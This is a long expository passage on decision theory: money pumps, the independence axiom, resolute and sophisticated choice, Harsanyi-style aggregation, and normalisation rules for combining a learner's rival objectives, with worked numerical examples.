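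| What the agent does | Event does not occur | Event occurs, toss lost | Event occurs, toss won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses both offers | $0 | $0 | $3,000,000 |
| Refuses to pay, then takes the million | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Pays at the start | −$100 | −$100 | $2,999,900 |

The agent loses at its first choice, because paying leaves it $100 worse off in every column than refusing both offers would. But the agent could not expect itself to refuse both, so it paid the $100 to protect itself against its own later choice.

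This pump works only against strict reversals. An agent also violates the independence axiom if it prefers X to Y but is indifferent between them once each is mixed with Z. Gustafsson handles this case by making X slightly worse while keeping it preferable to Y. The agent then prefers the mixture containing Y to the one containing the worsened X, so its preference strictly reverses and the pump works. This step assumes completeness, transitivity, and that making one possible prize worse makes the whole lottery worse.

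Gustafsson uses another money pump against the preferences that the economist Maurice Allais made famous in 1953. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. In Gustafsson's scheme, a coin toss decides which pair of options the agent faces. On heads, the agent holds the 11 per cent chance of $1 million and would pay a fee to swap it for the 10 per cent chance of $5 million. On tails, it holds the three-outcome lottery and would pay a fee to swap it for the certain $1 million.

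Together, the two swaps leave the agent's odds unchanged, at a 5 per cent chance of $5 million, a 50 per cent chance of $1 million and a 45 per cent chance of nothing. Since the agent can foresee paying the fees, it will pay a smaller sum at the start to avoid the offers, although it could turn them all down for free.

### Planning around the later choice

The agent that pays $100 in the coin-toss pump uses sophisticated choice. It predicts what it will prefer at each later node and chooses the best plan it will actually carry out. It satisfies Hammond's consistency in subtrees but violates his consequentialism, because the shape of the tree affects what it gets. With the same two lotteries available, it takes the one-in-three chance of $3 million if it must choose outright, but ends up with a two-in-three chance of $1 million if it chooses in stages.

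*On The Independence Axiom*, a forum essay by Ihor Kendiukhov, originally claimed that sophisticated choice makes an agent immune to money pumps. Elliott Thornley objected in a comment that an agent is usually said to be money-pumped if it pays for something it could have kept for free, which a sophisticated agent may do. Kendiukhov accepted this and added a correction. A defender of sophisticated choice would have to argue that such a loss is not irrational when the agent could not have trusted itself to carry out the better plan. But only the agent's own preferences justify that distrust, and the money pump was meant as a criticism of those preferences.

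### Keeping to the plan anyway

The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed that an agent should instead choose the best plan for the whole decision tree and then carry it out, which he called resolute choice. A resolute agent with the million-dollar preferences plans to take the coin toss, refuses the trader's first offer, and later refuses the million, so it gets the lottery it wanted without paying anything.

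Defenders of resolute choice reject the premise that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. Gustafsson calls this premise decision-tree separability, and it plays the same role as Hammond's consistency in subtrees. The drawback is that a resolute agent might refuse a million dollars that it would have taken if the same choice had come first.

Gustafsson asks what the agent prefers when it refuses. If it still prefers the million, all things considered, it is choosing against its own preference. The plan may have been the best way to get what it wanted at the start, but it no longer is. If adopting the plan changed its preferences, it escaped the money pump only by giving up the preferences that the pump was meant to criticise. Gustafsson also considers an agent that prefers to keep to its plans for their own sake. He replies that this preference belongs in the agent's description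 of the outcomes, and that it is hard to see why a past decision should matter once the reasons for it have gone. Hammond likewise thinks an earlier resolution has no force unless keeping it is itself one of the consequences that matter.

Adopting a plan might instead make it impossible to deviate. Gustafsson finds this implausible because people can usually still break their plans. This objection is weaker for software, since a designer can build a program that computes a policy once and then executes it without reconsidering. His other reply still applies to software. He points out that the power to bind oneself, like Odysseus having himself tied to the mast, is an extra option that the original problem did not include. An agent without that option still faces the pump, and for an agent that has it, the drawbacks of using it may outweigh the benefits.

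Kendiukhov defends resolute choice with an example from ergodicity economics, which judges a gamble by how fast it would make wealth grow over time. He argues that such an agent has preferences about its whole future path, so they do not change along the way and it never has to act against them. Commenters were not convinced, because when each bet multiplies the agent's wealth, it chooses exactly as an expected-utility maximiser with logarithmic utility would, and that maximiser satisfies independence. Kendiukhov replied that the two agents differ when bets add fixed sums to wealth, and that a common component in two lotteries can change which evaluation applies. But agents that satisfy independence also keep to their plans, so another commenter asked for a case in which the agent keeps to a plan it would reject if it evaluated its options afresh. Without such a case, the example does not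 answer Gustafsson.

The essay also draws on a comment by Scott Garrabrant, who thinks that arguments for utility theory tacitly assume that once an agent observes something, it stops caring about the possible worlds in which the observation came out differently. An updateless agent still cares about those worlds, because it chooses one policy for all possible observations and judges that policy as a whole. It therefore has no reason to reconsider at the later node, so the money pump cannot start. However, an updateless agent could just as well choose the policy with the highest expected utility. Updatelessness removes one argument for independence, but it does not show that an agent should violate independence.

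### Do risks already taken still matter?

The economist Mark Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, defended another way to reject separability, in which the later preference depends on the risks the agent has already taken. At the decision node, the agent should compare the million and the coin toss as parts of the original lottery, including the one-in-three chance of nothing that it has just survived. It then still prefers the toss, so it follows its plan without acting against its preference. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, quote him as saying that a risk that did not materialise is gone "in the sense of having been consumed", which does not make it irrelevant.

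His best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children, whom Gustafsson calls Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose, so she violates independence. If Abigail wins the toss, the mother wants her to have the treat and sees no reason to toss again. Her preference after the toss depends on a possibility that is no longer open.

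Gustafsson answers that the mother cares about fairness, so Abigail getting the treat fairly and Abigail getting it unfairly are different outcomes. Once the outcomes include fairness, her preferences satisfy independence. Hammond would also describe consequences broadly enough to cover everything that matters. Kendiukhov objects that this makes independence unfalsifiable, because any pattern of choices would satisfy it under some description of the outcomes. Hammond admits that consequentialism is a tautology if the consequences can include anything, and that it has content only once someone has specified them. Gustafsson therefore limits what an agent can rationally care about, and excludes caring about avoiding money pumps for its own sake. This limit is a substantive claim about which concerns are reasonable, and dynamic consistency alone does not establish it.

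Machina's approach also has a practical drawback. An agent has to keep a record of the risks it has taken, and two agents facing identical options can choose differently because one of them narrowly avoided a loss years ago. The agent would also have to decide how far back to look, since including or leaving out an old risk could change its choice. An agent that satisfies independence can ignore its past risks.

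Gul and Lantto accept Machina's point that past risks may matter, but think they should matter only when they changed what the agent could get. If an option was best at the start, choosing it should still be acceptable at a later node where it remains available and the agent has no options it lacked at the start. They prove that, for agents who have continuous preferences and always prefer better chances of more money, this condition is equivalent to betweenness, a weaker axiom than independence. Betweenness requires that an agent who is indifferent between two lotteries also be indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two.

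Gul and Lantto show that betweenness is also equivalent to a condition that makes plans easier to compute. Suppose it is optimal to drive to work if it rains and cycle if it is sunny, and equally optimal to take the bus if it rains and walk if it is sunny. The condition requires that driving in the rain and walking in the sun also be optimal, so the agent can work out its choice for each kind of weather separately. Betweenness allows some preferences that violate expected utility, but not those of the mother, who prefers a coin toss to either of its results. Gul and Lantto suggest that such cases are about fairness when a prize cannot be divided, and may matter less to a theory of rational choice under risk.

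Researchers also disagree about what dynamic consistency means when probabilities are unknown. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Adding yellow to both bets reverses their preference, which violates the sure-thing principle in Hammond's theorem. Hill (2020) argues that standard treatments formalise dynamic consistency wrongly, and that a better formulation removes the conflict with theories that allow such preferences. If Hill is right, an agent could treat unknown probabilities differently from known ones and still be dynamically consistent.

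### One utility function, but which one?

An agent that accepts all of Hammond's conditions, including continuity, maximises the expected value of a single utility function. The argument does not restrict which function this is, so an agent could care only about R1, only about R2, or about neither, and still carry out every plan it makes. It could also follow the version of maximin that averages the lowest score in each outcome, which satisfies independence but is not a weighted sum of R1 and R2. Hammond reaches a sum over several people only by making further assumptions about how each person's interests count.

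## Does the consistency argument carry over to a combination of objectives?

Each of a learner's objectives can satisfy the expected utility axioms while their combination does not. The learner may then plan one choice and make another, although no objective has changed and nothing unforeseen has happened. For example, suppose a coin toss gives the learner B on heads and a choice between A and C on tails.

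```
          1/2
        +------ B (0, 8)
coin ---|
        | 1/2              +-- A (10, 0)
        +------ choice ----|
                           +-- C (5, 5)
```

A plan to take A on tails has expected scores of (5, 4), which is half of B's scores plus half of A's. A plan to take C has expected scores of (2.5, 6.5). With credences of 0.6 in R1 and 0.4 in R2, the three rules give these values:

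| Rule | Before the toss: plan A | Before the toss: plan C | After tails: A | After tails: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | **4** | 2.5 | 0 | **5** |
| Geometric | **4.57** | 3.66 | 0 | **5** |
| Weighted sum | **4.6** | 4.1 | **6** | 5 |

A learner using the maximin or the geometric rule plans to take A if the coin lands tails, but prefers C once it does. Before the toss, the chance of B already provides for R2, so the learner can favour R1 on tails. After tails, B is no longer possible, so the learner can't rely on it for R2. Under the weighted sum, the chance of B adds 1.6 to both plans, so it cannot affect which is better.

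Letting the learner choose at random doesn't remove the inconsistency. Under the maximin rule, the best plan is to take A with probability 0.8 on tails, for an expected score of 4.5 on each objective, but after tails the best choice is C for certain. Under the geometric rule, the best plan is to take A for certain on tails, but after tails the best choice is to take A with probability 0.2.

The money pump carries over too. A learner that foresees its switch to C expects (2.5, 6.5). Under either rule, it would give up half a point on each objective, whatever happens, to have C removed from the menu, because the resulting (4.5, 3.5) ranks higher. It could have had (5, 4) by keeping to its plan, without giving up anything.

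Even a learner that looks ahead cannot always avoid a worse result. Suppose a further option D scores 3 on each objective. On heads the learner chooses between B and D, and on tails between A and D. Before the toss, both rules favour taking B on heads and A on tails, for expected scores of (5, 4). But after the toss the geometric rule picks D either way, since A and B each have a zero, so a learner using it is certain to end up with (3, 3). Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, makes this kind of objection to an ethical view that gives extra weight to people with low expectations. He argues that the view prescribes sequences of choices that worsen everyone's expectations. The geometric rule is a view of this type, because it ranks options by the credence-weighted sum of the logarithms of their expected scores, and logarithms rise more slowly as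 scores grow.

### Consistency without addition

A learner can avoid these reversals without adding R1 and R2. The earlier variant of maximin takes the lower score in each final outcome and then averages these scores. This rule satisfies independence, so a learner that uses it plans C in the coin tree and then takes C.

The variant still violates ex ante Pareto. It ranks D for certain above a fair lottery over A and B, although the lottery has higher expected scores on both objectives (5 and 4, against D's 3 and 3).

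Mongin and Pivato (2018) distinguish judging prospects before uncertainty is resolved (ex ante) from judging them afterwards (ex post). The maximin rule applies ex ante and the variant applies ex post. The two approaches give the same result for a weighted sum.

So the consistency argument establishes only that the learner should have some utility function over outcomes. Justifying addition also requires ex ante Pareto, and with both conditions Harsanyi's theorem applies. Ex ante Pareto is hard to reject for rival hypotheses, because a learner that takes D instead of the lottery does worse in expectation whichever hypothesis is right. When the objectives belong to two people, both still expect more from the lottery, but one will certainly end up with nothing, and some people think this counts against the lottery.

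### Choosing before or after the toss

Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, studied rules that select one list of utilities from every convex set of available lists. His linearity condition requires that, when a coin toss will decide which of two sets the chooser faces, the rule gives the same expected utilities whether it is applied before the toss, to all the available plans, or after it, to whichever set has come up. He proved that any linear rule that always selects a Pareto-optimal list must be utilitarian, which here means that it maximises a weighted sum of utilities with fixed, but not necessarily equal, weights. *Linear and Utilitarian Choice Functions* (2022) adds that, for two people, the rules that are linear and meet a weak Pareto condition are the utilitarian ones that break ties in an egalitarian way.

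Myerson's other theorem replaces linearity with concavity, under which choosing before the toss is at least as good for everyone as choosing after it. If the rule also selects Pareto-optimal lists and keeps the same selection when unselected options are removed, it must be either utilitarian or egalitarian. An egalitarian rule gives all parties the largest equal gain possible. In the example with D on both sides of the coin, an egalitarian choice after the toss gives 3 on each objective. Before the toss, the learner could plan to take B on heads and A with probability 0.8 on tails, for 4.3 on each. An egalitarian learner therefore has a reason to choose early and bind itself to that choice.

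This nearly proves that objectives must be combined by adding them if timing is not to matter. But Myerson's theorem covers only rules that use lists of expected utilities. It does not cover the learner that averages the lower final score, because that average depends on which scores occur together.

### Hammond's route to a sum

Hammond reaches addition without assuming ex ante Pareto. He applies his conditions on behaviour in decision trees to a society, which must then maximise the expected value of some function. Each member has personal consequences, which include everything ethically relevant to that person. Two further premises connect the members to the society:

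- Only each individual's own prospects matter. Two lotteries are equally good if every individual faces the same probabilities of personal consequences in both, however one person's luck is correlated with another's.
- Choices that affect one individual follow that individual's welfare norm. If a decision can change only Ann's prospects, society does what is right for Ann, whatever fixed prospects the others have.

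Suppose two lotteries, P and Q, are equally good for each member of society. Replacing Ann's prospects under Q with those she has under P affects only Ann, and the change is neutral for her, so it is neutral for society. The same is true when Bob's prospects are replaced, and then each of the others'. Everyone then has the prospects that P offers, and correlations between people's prospects do not matter, so P and Q are equally good for society. This is Pareto indifference, from which Harsanyi's theorem gives a weighted sum of individual welfare functions. Every weight is positive, because whatever is better for Ann must be better for society when only Ann is affected. Hammond then rescales each person's welfare function to absorb its weight, which leaves a plain sum.

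The rules that do not add fail at different points in this argument. A fair lottery over A and B gives R1 equal chances of 10 and 0, and R2 equal chances of 8 and 0. So does a fair lottery over (10, 8) and (0, 0). Hammond's first premise therefore makes the two lotteries equally good, but the learner that averages the lower final score values the first at 0 and the second at 4. The maximin rule breaks the other premise, because it ranks 1 and 10 on R1 equally when R2 is stuck at 0. The geometric rule satisfies both premises as long as all scores are positive, but it fails the earlier requirement of consistent behaviour, as the coin tree shows.

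### Do Hammond's premises suit one learner?

Ignoring correlations is reasonable when the objectives are rival hypotheses. If R1 is true, the score for R2 doesn't matter, so neither does whether the two scores rise together. When the objectives belong to two people, someone who cares about equality may well prefer that both win or both lose. And when the objectives are parts of a single value, such as food and water, ignoring correlations is plainly wrong. A 50% chance of having both and otherwise neither is better than being sure of exactly one, even if the chance of getting food is the same in both cases, and likewise for water.

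The premise about choices that affect only one individual also fits rival hypotheses. A choice that changes only the prospects for R1 makes a difference only if R1 is true, so it should be made according to R1. But the learner may face few such choices. Hammond imagines giving each person their own separate version of the social state, and admits that this may well be impossible in practice. A learner's objectives all apply to the same world. If R1 rewards a clean room and R2 rewards a clean room with the vase intact, most actions that change one score also change the other, so prospects can no longer be replaced one objective at a time, as the proof requires. A designer can still assume Pareto indifference directly, as Harsanyi did, but then has to defend it as a premise.

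Hammond's sum also depends heavily on the functions it adds. By definition, each person's welfare function represents the right decisions when only that person is affected, rather than measuring their happiness or satisfied preferences. Hammond acknowledges that the indeterminacy has moved from the form of the sum into these functions. A reward learner gets its objectives from data, so it cannot assume that they already include the right weights.

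### Fair chances and equal outcomes

A well-known objection to Harsanyi is that independence is too strong a requirement for a society. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, set out the dispute with three lotteries for two people:

| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Shared luck | Ann and Bob both do well | Ann and Bob both do badly |
| Fair toss | Ann does well, Bob badly | Bob does well, Ann badly |
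| Fixed winner | Ann does well, Bob badly | Ann does well, Bob badly |

If Ann and Bob count equally, a sum of their utilities ranks the three lotteries as equal. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, Diamond (1967) argued that the fair toss is better than the fixed winner because it gives Bob a chance. Independence rules out this preference, as it did for the mother with one treat. McCarthy and colleagues credit Myerson with the case for preferring shared luck to the fair toss, on the grounds that Ann and Bob then always end up equal. Someone who agrees with Diamond objects to applying independence to society's preferences, while someone who prefers shared luck objects to the assumption that only each person's own prospects matter.

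Bradley and Stefánsson note in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that arguments from dynamic inconsistency have mostly targeted people who dislike risk or unknown probabilities, although similar arguments apply to preferences for fairness.

In the laboratory experiment reported in *When Fairness Isn't Fair*, the most common pattern was to choose the option with fair chances before the uncertainty was resolved and switch to the option with fair outcomes afterwards. To test whether this was inconsistency, the researchers examined whether people wanted to commit in advance and what they planned to do in each contingency. People who foresee a change of mind and regret it should want to commit, whereas people who think that fairness requires different things at different times can plan the switch and leave the choice open. The results strongly supported the second explanation. This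 undermines the claim that the subjects were confused, but planning the switch does not prevent a worse result. In the example with D on both sides of the coin, a learner that planned its switch would still get (3, 3) instead of (5, 4).

Diamond's objection is a real reason to doubt the sum when the objectives stand for people, but not when they are rival hypotheses.

### The couple who keep to their plan

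Scott Garrabrant, who defends multiplying expected utilities, gives an example in which two people combine their preferences in a way that violates independence and still keep to their plan. Alice wants to live in Atlanta and Bob, more strongly, wants to live in Boston, so they would choose Boston if these were the only options. But Bob also has an 80 per cent chance of a job offer in California, which would be much better for him and about as good as Boston for Alice. They agree to move to California if the offer comes, and otherwise to Atlanta, since Bob already does so well in expectation.

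The geometric rule with equal weights can produce this pattern. It gives the same ranking as multiplying the two expected scores. Suppose the cities have the following scores.

| Option | Bob | Alice | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Boston | 4 | 1 | **4** |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 8.2 | 1.4 | **11.48** |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 8.8 | 1 | 8.8 |

When the offer does not come, someone proposes to sell the couple a move to Boston for a penny, expecting them to return to their original preference. They refuse, because they still count the possible worlds in which Bob went to California. Garrabrant thinks that even if they never discussed a plan beforehand, they should follow the one they would have made. Like resolute choice, this blocks the money pump.

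One objection is that Bob could have promised to compensate Alice, which might have left both better off. Garrabrant answers that he means decisions too large for such payments. Another objection is that Bob ended up with neither California nor Boston, and he doesn't benefit from the good luck he might have had.

The couple's behaviour challenges adding less than it seems to. Suppose they added their scores and counted Alice's twice. Before the news, the plan with Atlanta would lead by 11 to 10.8, and after it, Atlanta would beat Boston by 7 to 6. They would make the same plan and keep to it without special resolve. The violation of independence appears only when the tree changes. Without any chance of California, they would choose Boston, and a weighted sum allows that choice only if Alice's weight is at most one and a half times Bob's. So the couple's effective weights depend on the prospects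 they started with, and they have to decide how far back to look, as with Machina's approach.

### Can fairness be written into the outcomes?

The reply to the mother's case, that fairness belongs in the description of the outcomes, can also be made to Diamond and Garrabrant. Moving to Atlanta after losing a good chance of moving to California can count as a different outcome from moving to Atlanta when California was never possible. Karni (1996), in *Social welfare functions and fairness*, formalizes this by including procedural fairness in the definition of a social state. He shows that a welfare function of Harsanyi's type then avoids Diamond's criticism and reflects the idea of fairness held by the members of society.

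If Ann and Bob care about how the winner was chosen, fairness is part of their own objectives, and society can add those up. If they don't care but the combination still favors fair procedures, it will rank Ann winning by a coin toss above Ann winning by decree, although the two are equally good for Ann and equally good for Bob. That breaks Pareto indifference, so the combination can't be a weighted sum of their objectives. Learned reward models usually score an answer and not how the system selected it, so a designer who wants fair procedures would have to add a term that none of the objectives contains.

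Redescribing outcomes weakens the consistency argument here, as it does for a single agent. If "A after missing a chance of B" counts as a different outcome from plain A, the maximin learner in the coin tree could value it more highly than plain A and carry out its plan without a reversal. Designers therefore need reasons for treating outcomes as the same or different that do not depend on which rule they hope to defend.

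*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) makes a related point about a single agent. If an agent's attitudes to uncertain prospects help define its ends, its behaviour in a decision tree cannot show that it is irrational, because it may be getting what it cares about. This defence is weak for a learner that is meant to serve whichever of R1 and R2 is true, because its ends are given by functions that score outcomes. A preference among prospects that lowers the expected score on both functions serves neither end.

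### Adding without expected utility

McCarthy and colleagues show that much of Harsanyi's picture survives without any of the expected utility axioms. They start with a single ranking of prospects, which expresses how good each prospect is for whoever faces it, so comparisons between people are built in. This ranking may violate independence or continuity, and it may leave some prospects unranked. Their three axioms then link it to society's ranking:

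- Anteriority: if everyone faces the same prospect under two lotteries, the lotteries are equally good.
- Reduction to Prospects: if everyone is certain to end up equally well off, society ranks lotteries as the individual ranking does.
- Two-Stage Anonymity: if a lottery is a mixture of two others, swapping the people's places in one of them makes no difference.

The proof starts with any lottery and mixes, with equal chances, all the versions of it that result from swapping people's places. By Two-Stage Anonymity, this mixture is as good as the original. In the mixture everyone faces the same prospect, the average of the prospects people had in the original lottery. By Anteriority, the mixture is as good as a lottery in which everyone faces that average prospect and all are sure to end up equal. Reduction to Prospects ranks lotteries of this kind by the prospect everyone shares, so society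 must rank all lotteries by the prospect of someone who has an equal chance of being each person.

If the individual ranking maximises expected utility, society maximises expected total utility, as in Harsanyi's theorem. Otherwise the result can be quite different. In one of the paper's examples, people are cautious and weight each possible gain by the square of the probability of getting at least that much. For two people, society values a sure outcome at three quarters of the lower score plus one quarter of the higher. On the running example's scores, A is worth 2.5 and C is worth 5, so society prefers C. Society is still indifferent among shared luck, the fair toss and the fixed winner, which satisfies neither Diamond nor those who prefer shared luck.

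Society's ranking can then conflict with Pareto. Suppose Bob has 10 for certain, and Ann can have either 3 for certain or a coin toss between 10 and 0. The cautious ranking values the sure 3 at 3 and the toss at 2.5, so the sure 3 is better for Ann. But society values each option as if for someone with an equal chance of being Ann or Bob. With the toss, that person has a 75 per cent chance of 10, so society values the toss at 5.625 and the sure 3 at 4.75. It would choose the toss, although that is worse for Ann and no different for Bob. McCarthy and colleagues prove a general result that explains this conflict. If their axioms hold for populations of every size, Pareto conditions on society's ranking are equivalent to independence conditions on the individual ranking, at least for mixtures with rational probabilities. They also prove that Two-Stage Anonymity and a strong form of Pareto are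 enough by themselves to imply that society maximises a form of expected total utility. Independence then follows from those two conditions, without any assumptions about plans or decision trees.

Their theorem treats people equally, so a learner with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would have to imagine five people, three scored by R1 and two by R2. For rival hypotheses, the average prospect is literally the learner's probability distribution over its score on the true objective. Option A offers a 60 per cent chance of 10 and a 40 per cent chance of 0, while C offers 5 for certain. A learner could choose C because it is cautious about its true score, without caring about fairness. If it maximises the expected square root of the score, for example, A is worth 1.90 and C is worth 2.24. This learner keeps to its plans, and it adds the square roots of the scores rather than the scores themselves. It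 also prefers a sure (3, 3) to a fair lottery over A and B, by 1.73 to 1.51, which violates ex ante Pareto for the original scores. If those scores are VNM utilities, they already reflect how much risk is worth taking on each objective, so taking square roots counts caution twice.

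## How can objectives on different scales be added?

In the running example, we have so far treated a point on R1 as worth as much as a point on R2, although the unit of a VNM utility is only a convention. If we multiply every score on R2 by a positive number k, the weighted sums become 6 for A, 3.2k for B and 3 + 2k for C.

| Value of k | Option with the highest weighted sum |
|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | A |
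| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | C |
| Above 2.5 | B |

So a learner could justify any of the three options by choosing a suitable unit for R2, and neither the credences nor R2's ranking favours one unit over another.

Moral philosophers call this the problem of intertheoretic comparisons. Suppose a policy would halve average well-being and quadruple the population. The policy is wrong according to average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average well-being, but right according to total utilitarianism, because total well-being doubles. To weigh the theories against each other, we need to know whether adopting the policy if average utilitarianism is true would be a worse mistake than rejecting it if total utilitarianism is true, and neither theory provides a way to compare the two.

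### Setting the unit by the spread of the scores

One response uses nothing but the scores. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, study rules that rescale the objectives until some statistic is the same for all of them. The main rules divide each objective R by one of these quantities:

- range: max R − min R
- mean-max: max R − mean R
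- variance: √(mean of (R − mean R)²), which is the standard deviation

Economists call range normalisation the zero-one rule, and the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed it for moral theories in 2000. Andrew Sepielli raised mean-max as a criticism of Lockhart, asking why anyone should equalise the maximum and the minimum rather than the mean and the maximum. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors defend variance normalisation.

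In the running example, the mean scores of A, B and C are 5 on R1 and 4.33 on R2. The value of k that each rule implies is R1's divisor divided by R2's.

| Rule | Divisor for R1 | Divisor for R2 | Implied k | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 10 | 8 | 1.25 | A |
| Mean-max | 5 | 3.67 | 1.36 | A |
| Variance | 4.08 | 3.30 | 1.24 | A |

With range normalisation, for instance, A has a weighted sum of 0.60, C has 0.55 and B has 0.40.

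### The case for variance

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge the rules by a "principle of equal say", which requires that theories with equal credence have equal influence on decisions. Mean-max violates it for objectives that are mirror images. Suppose nine options score 10 and one scores 0. The mean is 9, so the gap between mean and maximum is 1. In the mirror image, nine options score 0 and one scores 10, so the mean is 1 and the gap is 9. Mean-max therefore makes a point on the original objective count nine times as much as a point on its mirror image.

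Range normalisation treats those two alike but gives too much influence to objectives that put almost every option at one of two extremes. In an example from the same paper, Sophie has 99 per cent credence in a form of utilitarianism whose scores run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1 per cent in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. Range normalisation makes the lie as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so it implies that she should tell the truth, even if her credence in the absolutist theory were one in a hundred million.

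Two formal arguments support normalising variance. The first treats an objective's scores as the coordinates of a point, so that R1 is the point (10, 0, 5). An objective that scored every option equally would have no influence, so an objective's distance from the nearest such point can measure its influence. For R1 that point is (5, 5, 5), at a distance of 7.07. For R2 the distance is 5.72. These distances are proportional to the standard deviations, so equalising them normalises variance. This result depends on using Euclidean distance. If distance is instead the largest difference on any one coordinate, the same argument supports normalising range, and the argument's proponents concede that geometry alone does not settle which normalisation to use.

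The other argument for equalising variances comes from voting theory. Suppose we know nothing about the rest of the learner's objectives, and we give one of them a little more credence. The chance that this changes the decision from one option to another is proportional to the difference between their scores on that objective. The benefit of the change, measured by the same objective, is also proportional to that difference. The expected benefit is therefore proportional to the squared difference, which averages twice the variance for two options drawn at random. So if we want each objective to gain equally from the same extra credence, we have to equalise their variances.

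It is less clear whether equal influence is the right aim. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors report an objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, and they disagree among themselves about whether equal influence bears on how theories actually compare. The objection is strong when the objectives are rival hypotheses with a genuine common scale. If a mistake about R2 would do ten times as much harm as a mistake about R1, shrinking R2 to match R1 makes the learner risk the more harmful mistake too often. Equal influence is easier to defend when the objectives belong to different people, or when there is no common scale and the learner still has to act.

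### Tests for a normalisation

Stuart Armstrong worked on the same problem with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, but came to a different view. In his forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, he normalises each objective over all the policies an agent could follow and checks which rules have certain desirable properties.

| Property | Range | Mean-max | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives an objective and its reverse the same unit | Yes | No | Yes |
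| Ignores duplicate options | Yes | No | No |
| Ignores irrelevant differences between situations | Yes | Yes | No |

In the running example, adding an exact copy of B moves the mean on R2 closer to its maximum and the mean on R1 further from its maximum. This raises k from 1.36 to 2.27 under mean-max, and the learner switches from A to C. Under variance normalisation, k rises only from 1.24 to 1.27. A designer could avoid these changes by giving the copies a shared probability instead of counting them separately, but would first have to decide which options are copies.

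The last property concerns details that make no difference to any objective, such as the colour of the ink in a proposal. Suppose R2 depends on a single choice, and we then add ink colour to the description, so that the learner chooses separately for blue and black ink, which are equally likely. A policy's score on R2 is now the average over two independent choices, which halves its variance over all policies. Variance normalisation therefore multiplies R2's weight by about 1.41. Armstrong considers this a big worry, because a learner could no longer leave irrelevant details out of its model of the world.

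Range normalisation passes every test in the table, but Armstrong doesn't see why the worst possible outcome should affect the unit. He also worries that it encourages extortion, since a threat can make the worst outcome worse. He was drawn to mean-max because an agent's job is to move the world from what a random policy would produce to the best the agent can achieve.

Armstrong later doubted that the random policy is well defined. It could mean producing random outputs, most of which do nothing, or choosing at random among outcomes. An option that leads to twenty further choices could count once or twenty times. The random policy also includes actions that are bad on every objective. Armstrong instead proposes picking one objective at random, according to the credences, and following the policy that is best for it. In the running example, this means A with probability 0.6 and B with probability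 0.4, for expected scores of 6 on R1 and 3.2 on R2. The gaps to the maximum are 4 and 4.8, so k is 0.83 and the learner takes A. Adding copies of B no longer affects the result. But the credences now count twice, because an objective with a high credence also has a smaller gap, which makes each of its points count for more. R1's weight per point is 1.8 times R2's, although the ratio of the credences is only 1.5.

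### When an option nobody wants changes the choice

Suppose the learner can also take option E, which scores −5 on R1 and 0 on R2. C is better than E on both objectives, so no sensible learner would take E. But adding E widens the range of R1 from 10 to 15. With range normalisation, the weighted sum is now 0.65 for C and 0.60 for A, so the learner picks C. The learner's choice also switches under the other rules.

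| Rule | Implied k without E | Choice | Implied k with E | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1.25 | A | 1.88 | C |
| Mean-max | 1.36 | A | 1.58 | C |
| Variance | 1.24 | A | 1.64 | C |

This makes plans unstable. Suppose the learner must first either take E or move on to a choice among A, B and C. While E is available, it plans to move on and take C. Once it has moved on, E is no longer available, and if it recalculates its scale, it takes A. It maximises a weighted sum at both points, but the weights change, and the argument that adding keeps plans stable depends on fixed weights.

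The instability can also leave the learner worse off on both objectives. While E is still available, a learner that foresees its switch to A would give up half a point on each objective to commit itself to C. It would get 4.5 on both, with a weighted sum of 0.605, when it could have had 5 on both by carrying out its plan. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, reports that Sepielli made this kind of objection to Lockhart, arguing that scaling by range within each decision can require an agent to choose a course of action that it knows is worse on every theory it takes seriously.

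Recalculating can even produce a cycle. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove this for every statistical rule that rescales within each decision. With only two options, any such rule gives the better option the same lead on every objective, so the learner compares the total credence in the objectives that favour each option. Suppose three objectives score options X, Y and Z as follows.

| Option | U (credence 0.4) | V (credence 0.3) | W (credence 0.3) |
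|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Y beats X by 0.7 to 0.3, Z beats Y by the same margin, and X beats Z by 0.6 to 0.4, which forms a cycle. If the learner instead used the table's scale for all three comparisons, the sums would be 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and there would be no cycle.

### Fixing the scale once

Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors prefer to normalise once, over all the decisions an agent might face, weighted by their probability. The weights have to be the agent's prior probabilities, from before it had any evidence. If it used its current probabilities, the scale would shift with each discovery, and the agent could again regret choices it had foreseen regretting. A fixed scale also allows stakes to differ between decisions. A lie might matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian, and a rule that rescales within each decision erases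 that difference.

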